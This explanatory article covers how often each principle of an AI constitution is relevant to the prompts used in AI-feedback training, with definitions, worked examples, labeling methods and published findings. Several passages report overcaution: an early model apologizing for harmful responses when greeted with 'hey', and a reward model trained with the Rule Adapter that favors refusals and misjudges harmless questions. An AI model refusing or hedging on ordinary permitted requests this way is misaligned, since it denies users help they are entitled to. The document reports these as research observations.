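# Measuring how often each principle of an AI constitution is relevant to the prompts used in AI feedback training

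## What does the prompt set do in AI feedback training on a constitution?

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in December 2022. Each principle (or clause) is usually one short instruction, such as to choose the less harmful of two responses. The method is a form of AI feedback, in which a model does work that earlier methods gave to paid human raters, either criticizing answers or picking the better of two.

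The method also needs a prompt set, a large collection of user messages that the model answers during training. A principle about medical advice can affect training only if some of those messages lead to answers that handle medical advice differently. So anyone who wants to know which principles shaped a model has to look at the prompts as well as the constitution. The simplest measure is each principle's activation rate, the share of prompts to which it is relevant.

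### The method step by step

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chat models. In that method, crowdworkers see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a preference model, which can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to produce answers with higher scores. Bai and colleagues kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model make the comparisons for harmlessness.

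Their procedure has two stages. The first starts with a model whose earlier training rewarded only helpfulness, so it will answer nearly anything. The researchers gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In one, the user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model names an app. They then asked the same model to critique its answer, for instance by listing the ways in which it was harmful, unethical or illegal, and to rewrite it without those faults. Each of the 16 principles consists of a critique request and a matching revision request. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, picking a principle at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

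In the second stage the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, a response pair. A judge model (Bai and colleagues call it the feedback model) reads the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labeled (A) and (B), and has to complete the words "The answer is:". The researchers did not simply take the letter. They read off the probability that the judge gave to each letter and normalized the two:

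$$p_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

A value of 0.9 means a strong preference for the first answer, and 0.5 means no preference. The preference model learns to predict these values. In a variant, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, which pushed nearly all the values close to 0 or 1. The researchers then limited the values to between 0.4 and 0.6, because the final model learned to give more extreme responses without that limit.

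This stage had its own list of 16 principles, and each comparison again used one of them at random. Before the final step, reinforcement learning, the preference model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons, one for each harmful prompt, and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

The judge's answer format has no option for "this principle does not apply here", so every comparison yields a number whether or not the principle was relevant. No principle appears in the reinforcement learning step, where the model receives only prompts and scores. The second list of principles can therefore affect the model only through the labels on response pairs, and a principle that never separated two answers in those pairs cannot influence the model later in training.

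### Where the prompts came from

People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a pretrained model prompted with a few examples generated the other 140,335. People wrote all 135,296 helpfulness prompts. For reinforcement learning, the researchers added 491,142 harmful and 474,300 helpfulness prompts, all model-generated, for a total of about 1.28 million. The constitution was applied only to the original 182,831 harmful prompts, which were used to produce the revisions and the AI-labeled comparisons.

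The human-written harmful prompts came from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. To collect such conversations for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers and asked them to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The workers were largely free to choose the topics. About 50 of them produced about 80 percent of the attacks. Some saved time with a template, asking for an insulting term for one target after another.

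Reviewers then tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behavior such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and animal abuse were among the rarer tags. In the full set of 38,961 attacks, Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 (a little over 2 percent) that tried to extract personal information. They saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python.

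So a few dozen prolific people largely settled what the human-written prompts were about. The model-written ones presumably carry much the same mix, because they imitate examples. For the constitution of 2022 this hardly mattered. Most of its 16 comparison principles ask for the less harmful or more ethical answer in slightly different words, and nearly every prompt was bait for a harmful answer, so the two fitted each other. Bai and colleagues even found that using more principles made no significant difference to how harmless the revised answers were. (These were research principles. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a plain-language summary from April 2023, notes that Claude itself used a different set.)

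Even here, one of the paper's examples pairs a prompt with an irrelevant principle. The prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision refuses, calls theft unethical and illegal, and suggests food banks. The principle randomly drawn for the fourth round was evidently the one about suitability for young children. The critique objects that the "frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children", and the fourth revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal. Nothing in the prompt suggests a child, but the model applied the principle anyway, and the answer got slightly worse.

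### Two constitutions, one prompt set

A bigger mismatch became possible once people outside Anthropic wrote the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements that training on a constitution could not satisfy, which left 275.

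To choose among those, the researchers used a measure that Polis provides, group-aware consensus. The software first sorts voters into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two. The consensus score of a statement $s$ is then the product, over the groups $g$, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with it:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

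Because the score is a product, a statement that one group supports and the other rejects scores low. The cutoff turned out to be 0.723. With two groups, a statement passes if just over 85 percent of each group agrees, or if 95 percent of one group and a little over 76 percent of the other do.

Anthropic's in-house "Standard" constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers wanted to give their training code a public constitution of similar size, so they went down the ranking of public statements until they also had 95. They merged statements that overlapped and reworded them as instructions to a judge, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints both documents, with 75 public principles and 58 Standard ones. Roughly half of their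 concepts overlap. The public list puts more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it more often names behavior to encourage, while the Standard list tends to name behavior to avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, following the 2022 procedure. They kept everything else the same, including the pretraining data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the number of training steps, the random seed, and the harmlessness prompts. This is the right experimental control, since any difference between the two models must then come from the constitutions.

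It also meant testing a new constitution on prompts that suited the old one. Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which preceded the paper of the same name, calls the shared prompt set "likely a mistake", because some public principles may not be relevant to any of the prompts. The team noticed the problem too late to fix it. The paper says more mildly that it "may have been better" to tailor the prompts to the public principles to get more relevant response pairs.

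### An accessibility principle meets a burglary

Under Principle 14 of the public constitution, the judge should favor the answer that shows more understanding of disabled people and is more "adaptable, accessible, and flexible" toward them. Suppose a prompt in the set asks for help with a burglary, and the model writes two answers. One refuses in a sentence, while the other refuses at more length and more kindly but includes a tip about which houses burglars prefer.

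If the random draw produces principle 66, which is about not encouraging unlawful acts, the judge should favor the short answer. The comparison is informative because the answers differ on what the principle covers. If the draw produces principle 14, neither answer has anything to do with disability, but the judge still has to put a probability on (A) and (B). A careful judge would split it evenly, and the preference model would learn nothing about accessibility from the comparison. A less careful judge might favor the kinder answer, and the preference model would then learn to prefer the answer with the burglary tip, even though the principle was about accessibility.

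Principle 14 would clearly matter for a prompt from a blind user who wants a table laid out for a screen reader, or from a wheelchair user planning a trip. Crowdworkers instructed to provoke a chatbot had little reason to write such prompts. They may well have written some that insult disabled people, since discrimination was a common topic, and the principle could matter for those. Its activation rate in the shared prompt set was therefore probably above zero, but only counting would show how far above.

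### What the two models did differently

The prompt set has little effect on most measures. The table gives the main scores from Huang and colleagues. The Elo ratings come from human raters' head-to-head choices between models. A higher Elo rating is better, and Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model, is fixed at zero.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, a broad knowledge test (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
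| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Standard model scores 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, a difference the researchers describe as only just statistically significant. A gap of that size means the Standard model wins about 53 comparisons in 100. The earlier blog post reported no significant difference on either rating.

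The clearest result is on social bias, which BBQ tests with questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, so that a model's reliance on stereotypes shows in its answers. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine of BBQ's social dimensions, and the drop was especially large for disability status and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the difference in bias as "clear but small". On a separate survey-based test, the Public model's answers matched US public opinion 2 to 3 percentage points less well across the political spectrum, which the researchers attribute to the model declining more often to give an opinion.

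Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the drop in disability bias. If so, principle 14 influenced the model despite the unsuitable prompts. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is weak. Bias also fell sharply for physical appearance, which no public principle mentions. The public list has several principles on fairness, objectivity and equal treatment, any of which could lower bias on all nine dimensions. And BBQ tests for stereotypes about disabled people, not whether answers are adaptable or accessible to them. Training a third model without principle 14 would have helped settle the question, as would counting the comparisons to which that principle was relevant.

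The experiment can't settle this question because none of its tests measured whether either model followed any particular principle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and list it as future work. Two of them did write a set of prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined and the Standard model wrote one. Only the public constitution has a principle favoring the response that is "least scary", and that principle seems to have affected the Public model. A judge could also often apply it to red-team prompts, since answers to violent requests can easily differ in how frightening they are. But these are single responses to prompts designed to produce a contrast, so they show that some distinctive principles may have had an effect, but not how many.

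The overall mix of training data also mattered. The first versions of both models were, in Anthropic's word, "annoying". An early model answered "hey" by apologizing for its previous inappropriate and harmful responses, though nothing in either constitution calls for this. The team traced the problem to the large share of harmlessness data in the preference model's training set, which had taught it to reward harmless answers far more than helpful ones. They fixed it by giving that data less weight.

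### Constitutions in training in 2026

Anthropic has since replaced its list of one-line principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains its reasoning. The document states that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of its two lead authors, discussed this role in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking in a personal capacity. A constitution can serve as instructions to a model, but he thinks its more important use is in "creating and grading training data".

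According to Anthropic's January 2026 post *Claude's new constitution*, Claude now uses the constitution to produce several kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Using it to create the conversations is new. In the 2022 method, the constitution guided critiques and comparisons, while the prompts came from elsewhere.

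Writing conversations with the constitution in view partly does what the 2023 team wished it had done. It doesn't guarantee adequate coverage of every part of the document, since a model that writes conversations about the constitution as a whole could easily produce a thousand about honesty and two about some narrower passage. The public constitution had 75 numbered items. The 2026 document has a short list of absolute prohibitions, but Carlsmith describes it as mostly relying on the model to weigh considerations and use holistic judgment. This makes activation rates harder to measure in one respect, because researchers must first decide where one principle ends and the next begins.

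## When does a principle count as relevant to a prompt?

Suppose someone wants to know how often principle 14 of the public constitution, which is about accessibility for disabled people, was relevant to Anthropic's red-team prompts. They could count the prompts that mention disability, or they could count the response pairs in which one answer served disabled people better than the other. Both counts would give an activation rate, but the two rates might not be close.

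### Four definitions

A principle can be relevant in at least four senses:

- *Topic*: the subject of the prompt falls under the principle. A labeler can judge this from the prompt alone.
- *Applicability*: the principle applies to the response pair, because at least one of the answers follows it or breaks it.
- *Difference*: one response follows the principle better than the other, which makes the comparison informative.
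- *Decision*: the principle settles which response wins, so leaving it out would change the result.

A principle can't decide a comparison unless it favors one of the answers, and it can't favor one unless it applies. So for any set of response pairs, the decision rate is at most the difference rate, which is at most the applicability rate. The topic rate can be higher or lower than any of these three.

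The definitions also require different data. A developer can label topics before any model has written an answer. Applicability and difference require the answers, and decision requires the answers, the rest of the constitution, and the rule for combining its principles.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a variant that needs only one response. They train models to critique and revise their own drafts under whatever constitution a deployer supplies. To make training examples, they had a larger model read each draft and pick out any principles that a revision could follow meaningfully better. This is close to the difference definition, with an imagined better answer as the second response. Under this variant, a principle that the draft already follows perfectly doesn't count as relevant, however well it fits the prompt.

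### One prompt, two responses, five principles

A parent writes that their eight-year-old daughter has a stomach ache and asks whether to keep her home from school. In response A, the model writes that it can't examine her and doesn't know the cause, but that a day at home is fine. In response B, it writes that it has raised three children of its own and that this is always nerves. It then suggests, in a much kinder tone, bed rest, sips of water and plain toast. Both responses end by advising the parent to call a doctor if the pain becomes severe or moves to the lower right of the girl's belly.

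The constitution in this invented example has five principles in order of priority. The highest one that favors an answer settles the comparison.

| Principle | Topic | Applicability | Difference | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not claim human experiences | No | Yes | Yes, favors A | Yes |
| Tell people when to call a doctor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Be warm | No | Yes | Yes, favors B | No |
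| When writing for a child, use simple words | Yes | No | No | No |
| Give practical advice on caring for sick children | Yes | Yes | Yes, favors B | No |

Three of the five principles are relevant by topic and three by difference, but only the principle on caring for sick children is relevant by both. Two labelers could therefore report the same overall rate while flagging mostly different principles.

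The principle about writing for a child is included because a labeler who judges by topic would probably mark it relevant. The prompt is about a child, but the parent will read the answer.

Response A wins here only because of the priority rule. If each principle counted equally, Response B would win two to one, and the principle about human experiences would not change the result.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this choice of rule matters. A model looked at response pairs with known human preferences and proposed principles that might explain them, a technique called inverse constitutional AI. It then voted on each pair under each principle separately. The researchers combined the votes in several ways and checked how often the results matched. With the same principles, majority vote and a model that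 judged freely with the whole list picked the same winner in only 73 percent of comparisons. Majority vote and a priority rule agreed in 83 percent.

A decision rate therefore depends on both the principle and how the principles are combined. When a model judges freely under the whole list, there is no record of which principle determined its choice. Clifford and colleagues point out that such a judge can also bring in criteria of its own. To find the decision rate, a researcher would have to delete one principle at a time and run the judge again.

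The decision rate is easier to bound because the 2022 method draws principles at random. A principle can decide a comparison only if it is drawn, so with 75 principles, each can decide at most about 1.3 percent of comparisons on average.

### How the topic misleads

A labeler sorting prompts by subject would file the parent's question under health or parenting, not honesty, but one of the answers contains a plain lie. The same can happen with almost any prompt. A user who asks for an opinion on a short story may get flattery in one answer and fair criticism in the other. Principles about honesty, flattery or overconfidence concern how a model answers, so they will rarely match a prompt's topic.

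Ordinary preference data provides some evidence of this. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that uses a model to compare the two responses in each pair on 40 traits. In three datasets of human preferences, the two responses differed on the trait "agrees with user even if factually incorrect" in 2 to 5 percent of pairs. It would be hard to find those pairs by searching the prompts for a subject.

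A prompt's topic can also make a principle look more useful to the judge than it is. Suppose a prompt asks for bomb-making instructions, and the model refuses both times in nearly the same words. A principle about dangerous information applies to both answers but gives the judge no reason to prefer either, so the pair is uninformative.

MultiPref, one of the datasets that Findeis and colleagues studied, takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but the two responses differed on the trait "suggests illegal activities" in only about 1 percent of its pairs. That would fit a dataset in which both responses usually refused illegal requests, but it is weak evidence because the figure doesn't show how many of the prompts asked for anything illegal.

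How often both responses in a pair are refusals depends on the model. A model with little safety training might refuse once and comply once, which would make the pair informative. After more training, the same model might refuse every time. The topic rate therefore depends only on the prompt set, while the other three rates also depend on the model that answered the prompts and can change during training.

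Topic is still useful because it is easy to label, and a prompt set with no medical questions will probably produce few pairs that differ on medical advice. Some methods consider both the prompt and the difference between responses. For example, *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scores each rule by adding its similarity to the prompt to the gap between the two responses.

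### The activation rate and its published versions

All four definitions fit the same formula. Take $N$ items, which are prompts for the topic definition and response pairs for the others. Let $r_i(p)$ equal 1 if the labeler marks principle $p$ as relevant to item $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{activation rate}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(p)$$

If a labeler marks a principle as relevant to 300 out of 10,000 pairs, that principle's rate is 3 percent. Several principles can be relevant to the same pair, so the rates in a coverage histogram don't have to add up to 100 percent.

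Their average means something quite concrete for the 2022 method. With $K$ principles and one random draw per comparison, the chance that the judge receives a principle relevant to the pair in front of it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{p}\text{activation rate}(p)$$

If 75 principles applied, on average, to 10 percent of prompts, the judge would use an inapplicable principle in nine out of ten comparisons.

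Published measures go by other names. Clifford and colleagues have a model give one of three votes for each principle $p$ on each pair $i$. The vote $v_i(p)$ is A, B or N/A (not applicable). With $y_i$ as the response that the human preferred, they define

$$\text{coverage}(p) = \frac{\#\{i : v_i(p) \neq \text{N/A}\}}{N}$$

$$\text{accuracy}(p) = \frac{\#\{i : v_i(p) = y_i\}}{\#\{i : v_i(p) \neq \text{N/A}\}}$$

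Coverage is an activation rate. Accuracy is the share of covered pairs on which the principle points to the answer the human chose. Clifford and colleagues count ties as N/A, so their coverage nominally follows the difference definition.

Their instructions to the voting model are looser. They reserve the N/A vote for rules that cannot apply to either text, offer no vote for a tie, and tell the model to choose the better fit when it is uncertain. This will turn many near-ties into votes, which raises measured coverage toward applicability. In the stomach-ache example, coverage is three principles out of five under the written definition. Under the instructions it would probably be four, because the model would have to pick a winner on when to call a doctor.

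*Feedback Forensics* deals with this by adding a vote. The model can answer A, B, both or neither, and it should answer "both" when a yes-or-no rule fits the two responses equally. Two identical refusals are a clear case. Only votes for A or B count as valid:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{n_{\text{valid}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Findeis and colleagues then ask whether people tend to choose the response that shows more of a trait. For this they use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

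$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of valid pairs on which the trait vote matches the human choice, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Their voting model sees the responses in shuffled order, so they set $p_e$ to 0.5, and kappa becomes simply $2p_o - 1$. Finally they multiply:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Strength is relevance multiplied by kappa, so a trait that is rarely relevant has a low strength even when it strongly predicts which response people choose. In their sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, in which users chose between anonymous models, more structured formatting was relevant in 71 percent of pairs and had a kappa of 0.24, for a strength of 0.17. Being more offensive was relevant in only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. People chose the more offensive response in about 87 percent of those 70 pairs, a kappa of 0.74,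 but the strength was 0.005.

Findeis and colleagues want to describe what a whole dataset rewards, so it makes sense for them to rank formatting first. Strength alone is not enough for checking a constitution, because a value near zero can mean either that a principle hardly ever came up or that it came up constantly and people ignored it when choosing.

As defined, coverage and relevance both leave out ties, so they measure something narrower than whether a principle suits the prompt. Suppose every prompt in a set is written to elicit slurs, and the model never uses them. A principle against slurs would be relevant to every prompt by topic, but its relevance as *Feedback Forensics* defines it would be zero. A low figure can therefore mean either that the principle didn't apply to the prompts or that the model already follows it. To tell these apart, a labeler has to record "both follow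 it", "both break it" and "does not apply" separately.

The wording of a principle also affects how often it counts as relevant. In the Chatbot Arena sample, the model labeled one response "more verbose" in 96 percent of pairs, but labeled one "more concise" in only 47 percent. These rates ought to be similar, because when one response is more verbose, the other should be more concise. The model may have treated conciseness as economy of expression rather than length. A developer who reworded a principle against long answers as one in favor of short ones could halve its measured rate without changing the prompts or responses.

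### Principles that apply everywhere and principles that apply sometimes

Some principles, such as honesty and clarity, apply to any answer. Others apply only when something in the conversation triggers them, such as a medical question or a sign that the user is a child. The pool of training principles that Bell and colleagues used includes both kinds, for example that responses should be friendly and that information should be presented in "an accessible and age-appropriate manner".

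Whether a principle is conditional or applies to every answer depends partly on where the model is used. Bell and colleagues compare a tutor for young children with a medical assistant, which need different principles. A principle about young readers applies to every answer the tutor gives, but it is conditional for a general chatbot.

For a universal principle, the difference rate is the useful measure. The applicability rate is close to 100 percent, so it is almost uninformative. The topic rate depends too much on how labelers interpret the question. A labeler who reads "is this prompt about honesty?" literally will flag almost no prompts, while one who thinks honesty always matters will flag all of them. Factual correctness matters wherever an answer states a fact, but in the three datasets from *Feedback Forensics*, it separated the responses in only 14 to 30 percent of pairs.

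For a conditional principle, the rate depends first on how often the trigger occurs. As long as responses can differ on a principle only when its trigger is present, the difference rate splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{difference}) = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{difference} \mid \text{trigger})$$

If 2 percent of prompts ask a medical question, and half of the resulting pairs differ in how carefully they give medical advice, the principle on medical advice has a difference rate of 1 percent. An honesty principle could have the same rate because it applies to every prompt but the model rarely lies. Adding medical prompts would raise the medical rate, but more prompts of the same kind would leave the honesty rate unchanged. To raise it, the developer would need prompts that tempt the model to lie, or answers from a less honest model.

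One percent may be too low even if it matches how often real users ask about their health. A developer may want far more medical prompts, because bad medical advice can do serious harm.

Researchers often treat breadth as a virtue in itself. In the survey in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people rated principles on several qualities, including "generality", meaning that a principle applies broadly across contexts. The original method in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), discarded by default any principle relevant to less than 10 percent of the data, to avoid rules too specific to generalize. That threshold is sensible for summarizing a preference dataset in a few lines, but it would be a bad test of what belongs in a constitution, since a rule about child users or weapons could easily fail it.

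A principle can also get a high rate by being vague. "Choose the better response" would separate nearly every pair but leave the whole decision to the judge. Clifford and colleagues found a milder form of this. Many of the principles a model first proposed were very narrow, such as one preferring the response with more specific hashtags, while the broader ones tended to be vague. The researchers filtered out the weak principles and had the model rewrite the middling ones. Average coverage on the training data rose from about 14 percent to about 51 percent across 18 combinations of dataset and model. With the broader principles, a model judging freely matched the human choice on new pairs 65.5 percent of the time, up from 64.5 percent. Simple majority voting improved more, from 60.7 to 64.6 percent, but both gains were much smaller than the rise in coverage.

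## How are prompts labeled with the principles they make relevant?

Calculating every activation rate for 10,000 prompts and a constitution of 75 principles requires 750,000 yes-or-no labels, one for each combination of prompt and principle. A program that searches for keywords labels them all in seconds. A language model that reads each combination separately has to process about 150 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The methods that need the least computation use only the prompt, so they measure relevance by topic.

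### Keyword lists

For each principle, someone lists words that suggest it, and a program marks the principle as relevant to every prompt that contains one of them. The list for principle 14 of the public constitution, on accessibility for disabled people, might include "wheelchair", "screen reader" and "blind". The program outputs a yes or no with any matching word beside it, which makes a wrong label easy to spot.

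Keyword matching will produce many wrong labels. "Blind" also matches blind dates and blind taste tests, and none of the keywords would identify a user whose hands shake too much to use a mouse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a small open model that screens user requests for safety, describes the same problem with violent words. People use them figuratively, as in "kill it in the market", and an arson investigator needs much the same vocabulary as an arsonist. The report also describes a case in which a model refused a translation job in Swahili and a filter that searched for English refusal phrases missed the refusal, which then entered the data under a harmless label.

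For each harmful topic, the HaloGuard developers listed the words that signal it and the innocent uses most likely to be mistaken for it. A keyword list for labeling relevance could include both kinds of entry. But even a careful list fails for principles about manner, such as honesty or warmth.

### Similarity between prompt and principle

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A developer embeds the 10,000 prompts and the 75 principles once each, which takes 10,075 runs of a small model, and then compares every prompt with every principle by simple arithmetic. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

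$$\text{sim}(x,u) = \frac{x \cdot u}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

Here $x$ and $u$ are the two lists of numbers. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. To turn these scores into labels, the developer has to set a cutoff or take the few highest-scoring principles for each prompt.

A single cutoff is hard to set because the range of scores varies between prompts. Li and colleagues compared prompts with 100 safety rules and give the scores for three examples. For a request for YouTube video topics about pets, the best match was a rule on animal welfare, at 0.26, and the worst was a rule on voting rights, at 0.11. For a request to role-play Chandler from the sitcom *Friends*, the voting rights rule was again the worst match, but it scored 0.18, so a cutoff of 0.17 would have marked all 100 rules as relevant. Labeling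 each prompt with its few best matches avoids this problem, but it gives every prompt the same number of labels, even when nothing in the constitution applies.

Similarity works better for a narrow target. After the Swahili incident, the HaloGuard developers compared each translation with 16 stock refusals in several languages. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine content between 0.40 and 0.61, so a cutoff of 0.72 separated them. However, they were matching refusals to refusals, while labeling prompts means matching a user's request to a principle written as an instruction to a judge. Writing a few sample prompts for each principle and comparing against those might help, but the scores would still measure only topic.

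### A trained classifier: the Rule Adapter

A multi-label classifier processes a prompt once and outputs a probability of relevance for every principle, so running it takes about as much compute for 100 principles as for 10. Training it requires thousands of examples labeled by people or by a larger model. Adding a principle to the constitution requires more labeling and retraining.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind, the Rule Adapter, to choose which five of 100 safety rules a judge should apply to a response pair. They meant it to replace the 2022 method's random draw of rules, which they compare to trying a cybercrime case under traffic law.

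GPT-4 wrote 400 rules, based partly on the public constitution, and the researchers removed near-duplicates until 100 were left. One of these favors the response that "best considers accessibility needs". The researchers took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real user conversations, and kept those that a small model rated as safety-related. They report about 5,000 prompts, although their appendix lists about 3,800 plus 500 that an uncensored model wrote. Six models answered each prompt, which gives 15 response pairs per prompt and about 63,000 in all.

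A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then rated the answers under every rule. When the researchers asked it for a score between 0 and 1, it nearly always returned 0, 0.5 or 1, which is too coarse for ranking 100 rules. So they asked whether the answer followed the rule and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These fluctuated when the rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a rule on protecting animals in a conversation about cybercrime. Adding a third option, "Irrelevant", fixed this by drawing probability away from the other two. The rating of an answer $y$ under rule $i$ became

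$$\psi_i(y) = P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No})$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and stays near 0 when the rule doesn't apply. With roughly 4,200 prompts, six answers each and 100 rules, this comes to about 2.5 million ratings. The classifier is cheap to run only because a much larger model did the labeling beforehand.

To choose the rules for a pair, the researchers gave each rule a score:

$$\text{score}_i = |\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)| + \gamma \cdot \text{sim}(x, u_i)$$

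The first term of the score is the discrepancy, which is how differently the two responses fare under the rule. The second is the cosine similarity between the prompt $x$ and the rule $u_i$, weighted by $\gamma = 2$. The five rules with the highest scores became the labels for that pair. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was then trained to predict these labels from the prompt and the two responses.

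In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a handbook on social media for the armed forces, and only response A discusses privacy and security. A rule on awareness of privacy rights has a discrepancy of 0.97 and is selected. A rule on authenticity in digital interactions is among the closest to the topic, with a similarity of 0.27, but both responses follow it, so its discrepancy is only 0.00025. Its score is about 0.54, lower than that of the fifth-ranked rule, which has a discrepancy of 0.57 and would score 0.77 even with the lowest similarity found for this prompt, 0.10. So the Rule Adapter learned to label prompts mainly by how much the responses differ on a rule, and less by how well the rule fits the topic.

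Li and colleagues also prove that choosing the rules with the largest discrepancies gives the most information about which response is truly better. The proof assumes that the further apart the two responses are rated under a rule, the more likely that rule is to favor the better one. The conclusion is unsurprising given that assumption, and it is not evidence that the ratings can be trusted. Some ratings look doubtful. For the YouTube topics about pets, the five selected rules included one on privacy-preserving practices, with a discrepancy of 0.53. The only apparent connection to privacy is that one response suggested videos about pet cameras.

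The Rule Adapter always picks five rules out of 100, so the average activation rate is 5 percent for any prompt set. A thousand cooking questions would get as many safety labels as a thousand requests for bomb-making instructions. The labels can show that one rule separates responses more often than another, but not how often any rule is relevant. Li and colleagues list the fixed number as a limitation and suggest keeping every rule whose discrepancy passes a threshold, which would give a usable rate.

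### What the adapter gained and lost

To test the adapter, the researchers made 1,000 new response pairs. The adapter chose five rules for each pair, the large Llama model rated both responses under them, and the response with the higher average rating was labeled better. The researchers used these labels to further train an existing reward model, which does the same job as a preference model. The safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, has 740 response pairs for which the better response is known, and the score is the percentage of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

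The table compares the adapter with other ways of labeling the pairs and includes two of the five subsets. Do Not Answer has questions that a model should refuse, and the XSTest subset has harmless questions that a model should answer even though they contain alarming words.

| How the training labels were made | Safety, overall | Do Not Answer | XSTest, should answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 92.7 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
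| Five rules per pair, picked by GPT-4 | 92.8 | 75.7 | 96.4 |
| The same five random rules throughout | 92.9 | 77.2 | 96.0 |
| Five random rules per pair | 93.3 | 79.9 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4 picks the winner, no rules | 93.4 | 79.4 | 96.0 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
| Five rules per pair, picked by the Rule Adapter | 95.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

The rules GPT-4 picked scored half a point lower than rules picked at random. That gap is about four response pairs, which is too small to show that GPT-4's picks were worse. But having a capable model choose rules for each pair didn't improve the score, which is puzzling.

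Li and colleagues discuss GPT-4's price but not its score. A likely explanation for the score is that GPT-4 chose rules by topic. The rules that best fit a subject are often ones that both responses follow, like the authenticity rule for the armed forces. If the responses nearly tie on all five rules, small rating errors decide which one wins. Another of the researchers' results fits this explanation. When they raised $\gamma$ from 2 to 10, which let topic dominate the selection, the safety score fell from 94.9 to 92.6, about the same as with GPT-4's picks.

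Unlike GPT-4, the adapter had also been trained on ratings from the same Llama model that later judged the new pairs, so it could pick rules on which that model was likely to rate the two responses differently. The benchmark tests the finished reward model, so a low score doesn't show that GPT-4 is bad at recognizing which rules apply. Testing that would require comparing its choices with careful human labels.

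The adapter's gain came almost entirely from Do Not Answer, where the reward model got about 19 more pairs right than before the extra training. On the harmless XSTest questions it got 8 more wrong, and its score of 93.2 is the lowest in that column. It seems to score refusals higher in general than it did before, which helps on this benchmark because refusing is the better response in 490 of the 740 pairs.

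The same thing happened when the researchers relabeled 5,000 of Anthropic's human-labeled pairs. The adapter's labels led to a higher safety score than the human labels (93.7 against 91.2) but a lower score on the harmless questions (89.6 against 94.0). Outside safety, the original reward model lost 4.4 points on ordinary chat and 2 on reasoning, and gained about 1 on harder chat questions.

Part of the lead may also be luck. Li and colleagues chose both $\gamma$ and the number of rules based on scores on the same benchmark. The average score with five rules was 94.9 over two training runs, while the scores for every other number they tried, from 1 to 100, were between 93.6 and 94.2. There is no obvious reason why five rules should work so much better than three or ten.

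### Asking a language model

The most direct method is to show a language model the prompt, the responses and a principle, and ask whether the principle applies. The rating question that Li and colleagues used is a good template because it has separate answers for when a response follows the rule, when it breaks the rule and when the rule is irrelevant. One minus the probability of "Irrelevant" gives a score for applicability. Comparing the two responses' ratings shows whether they differ on that principle.

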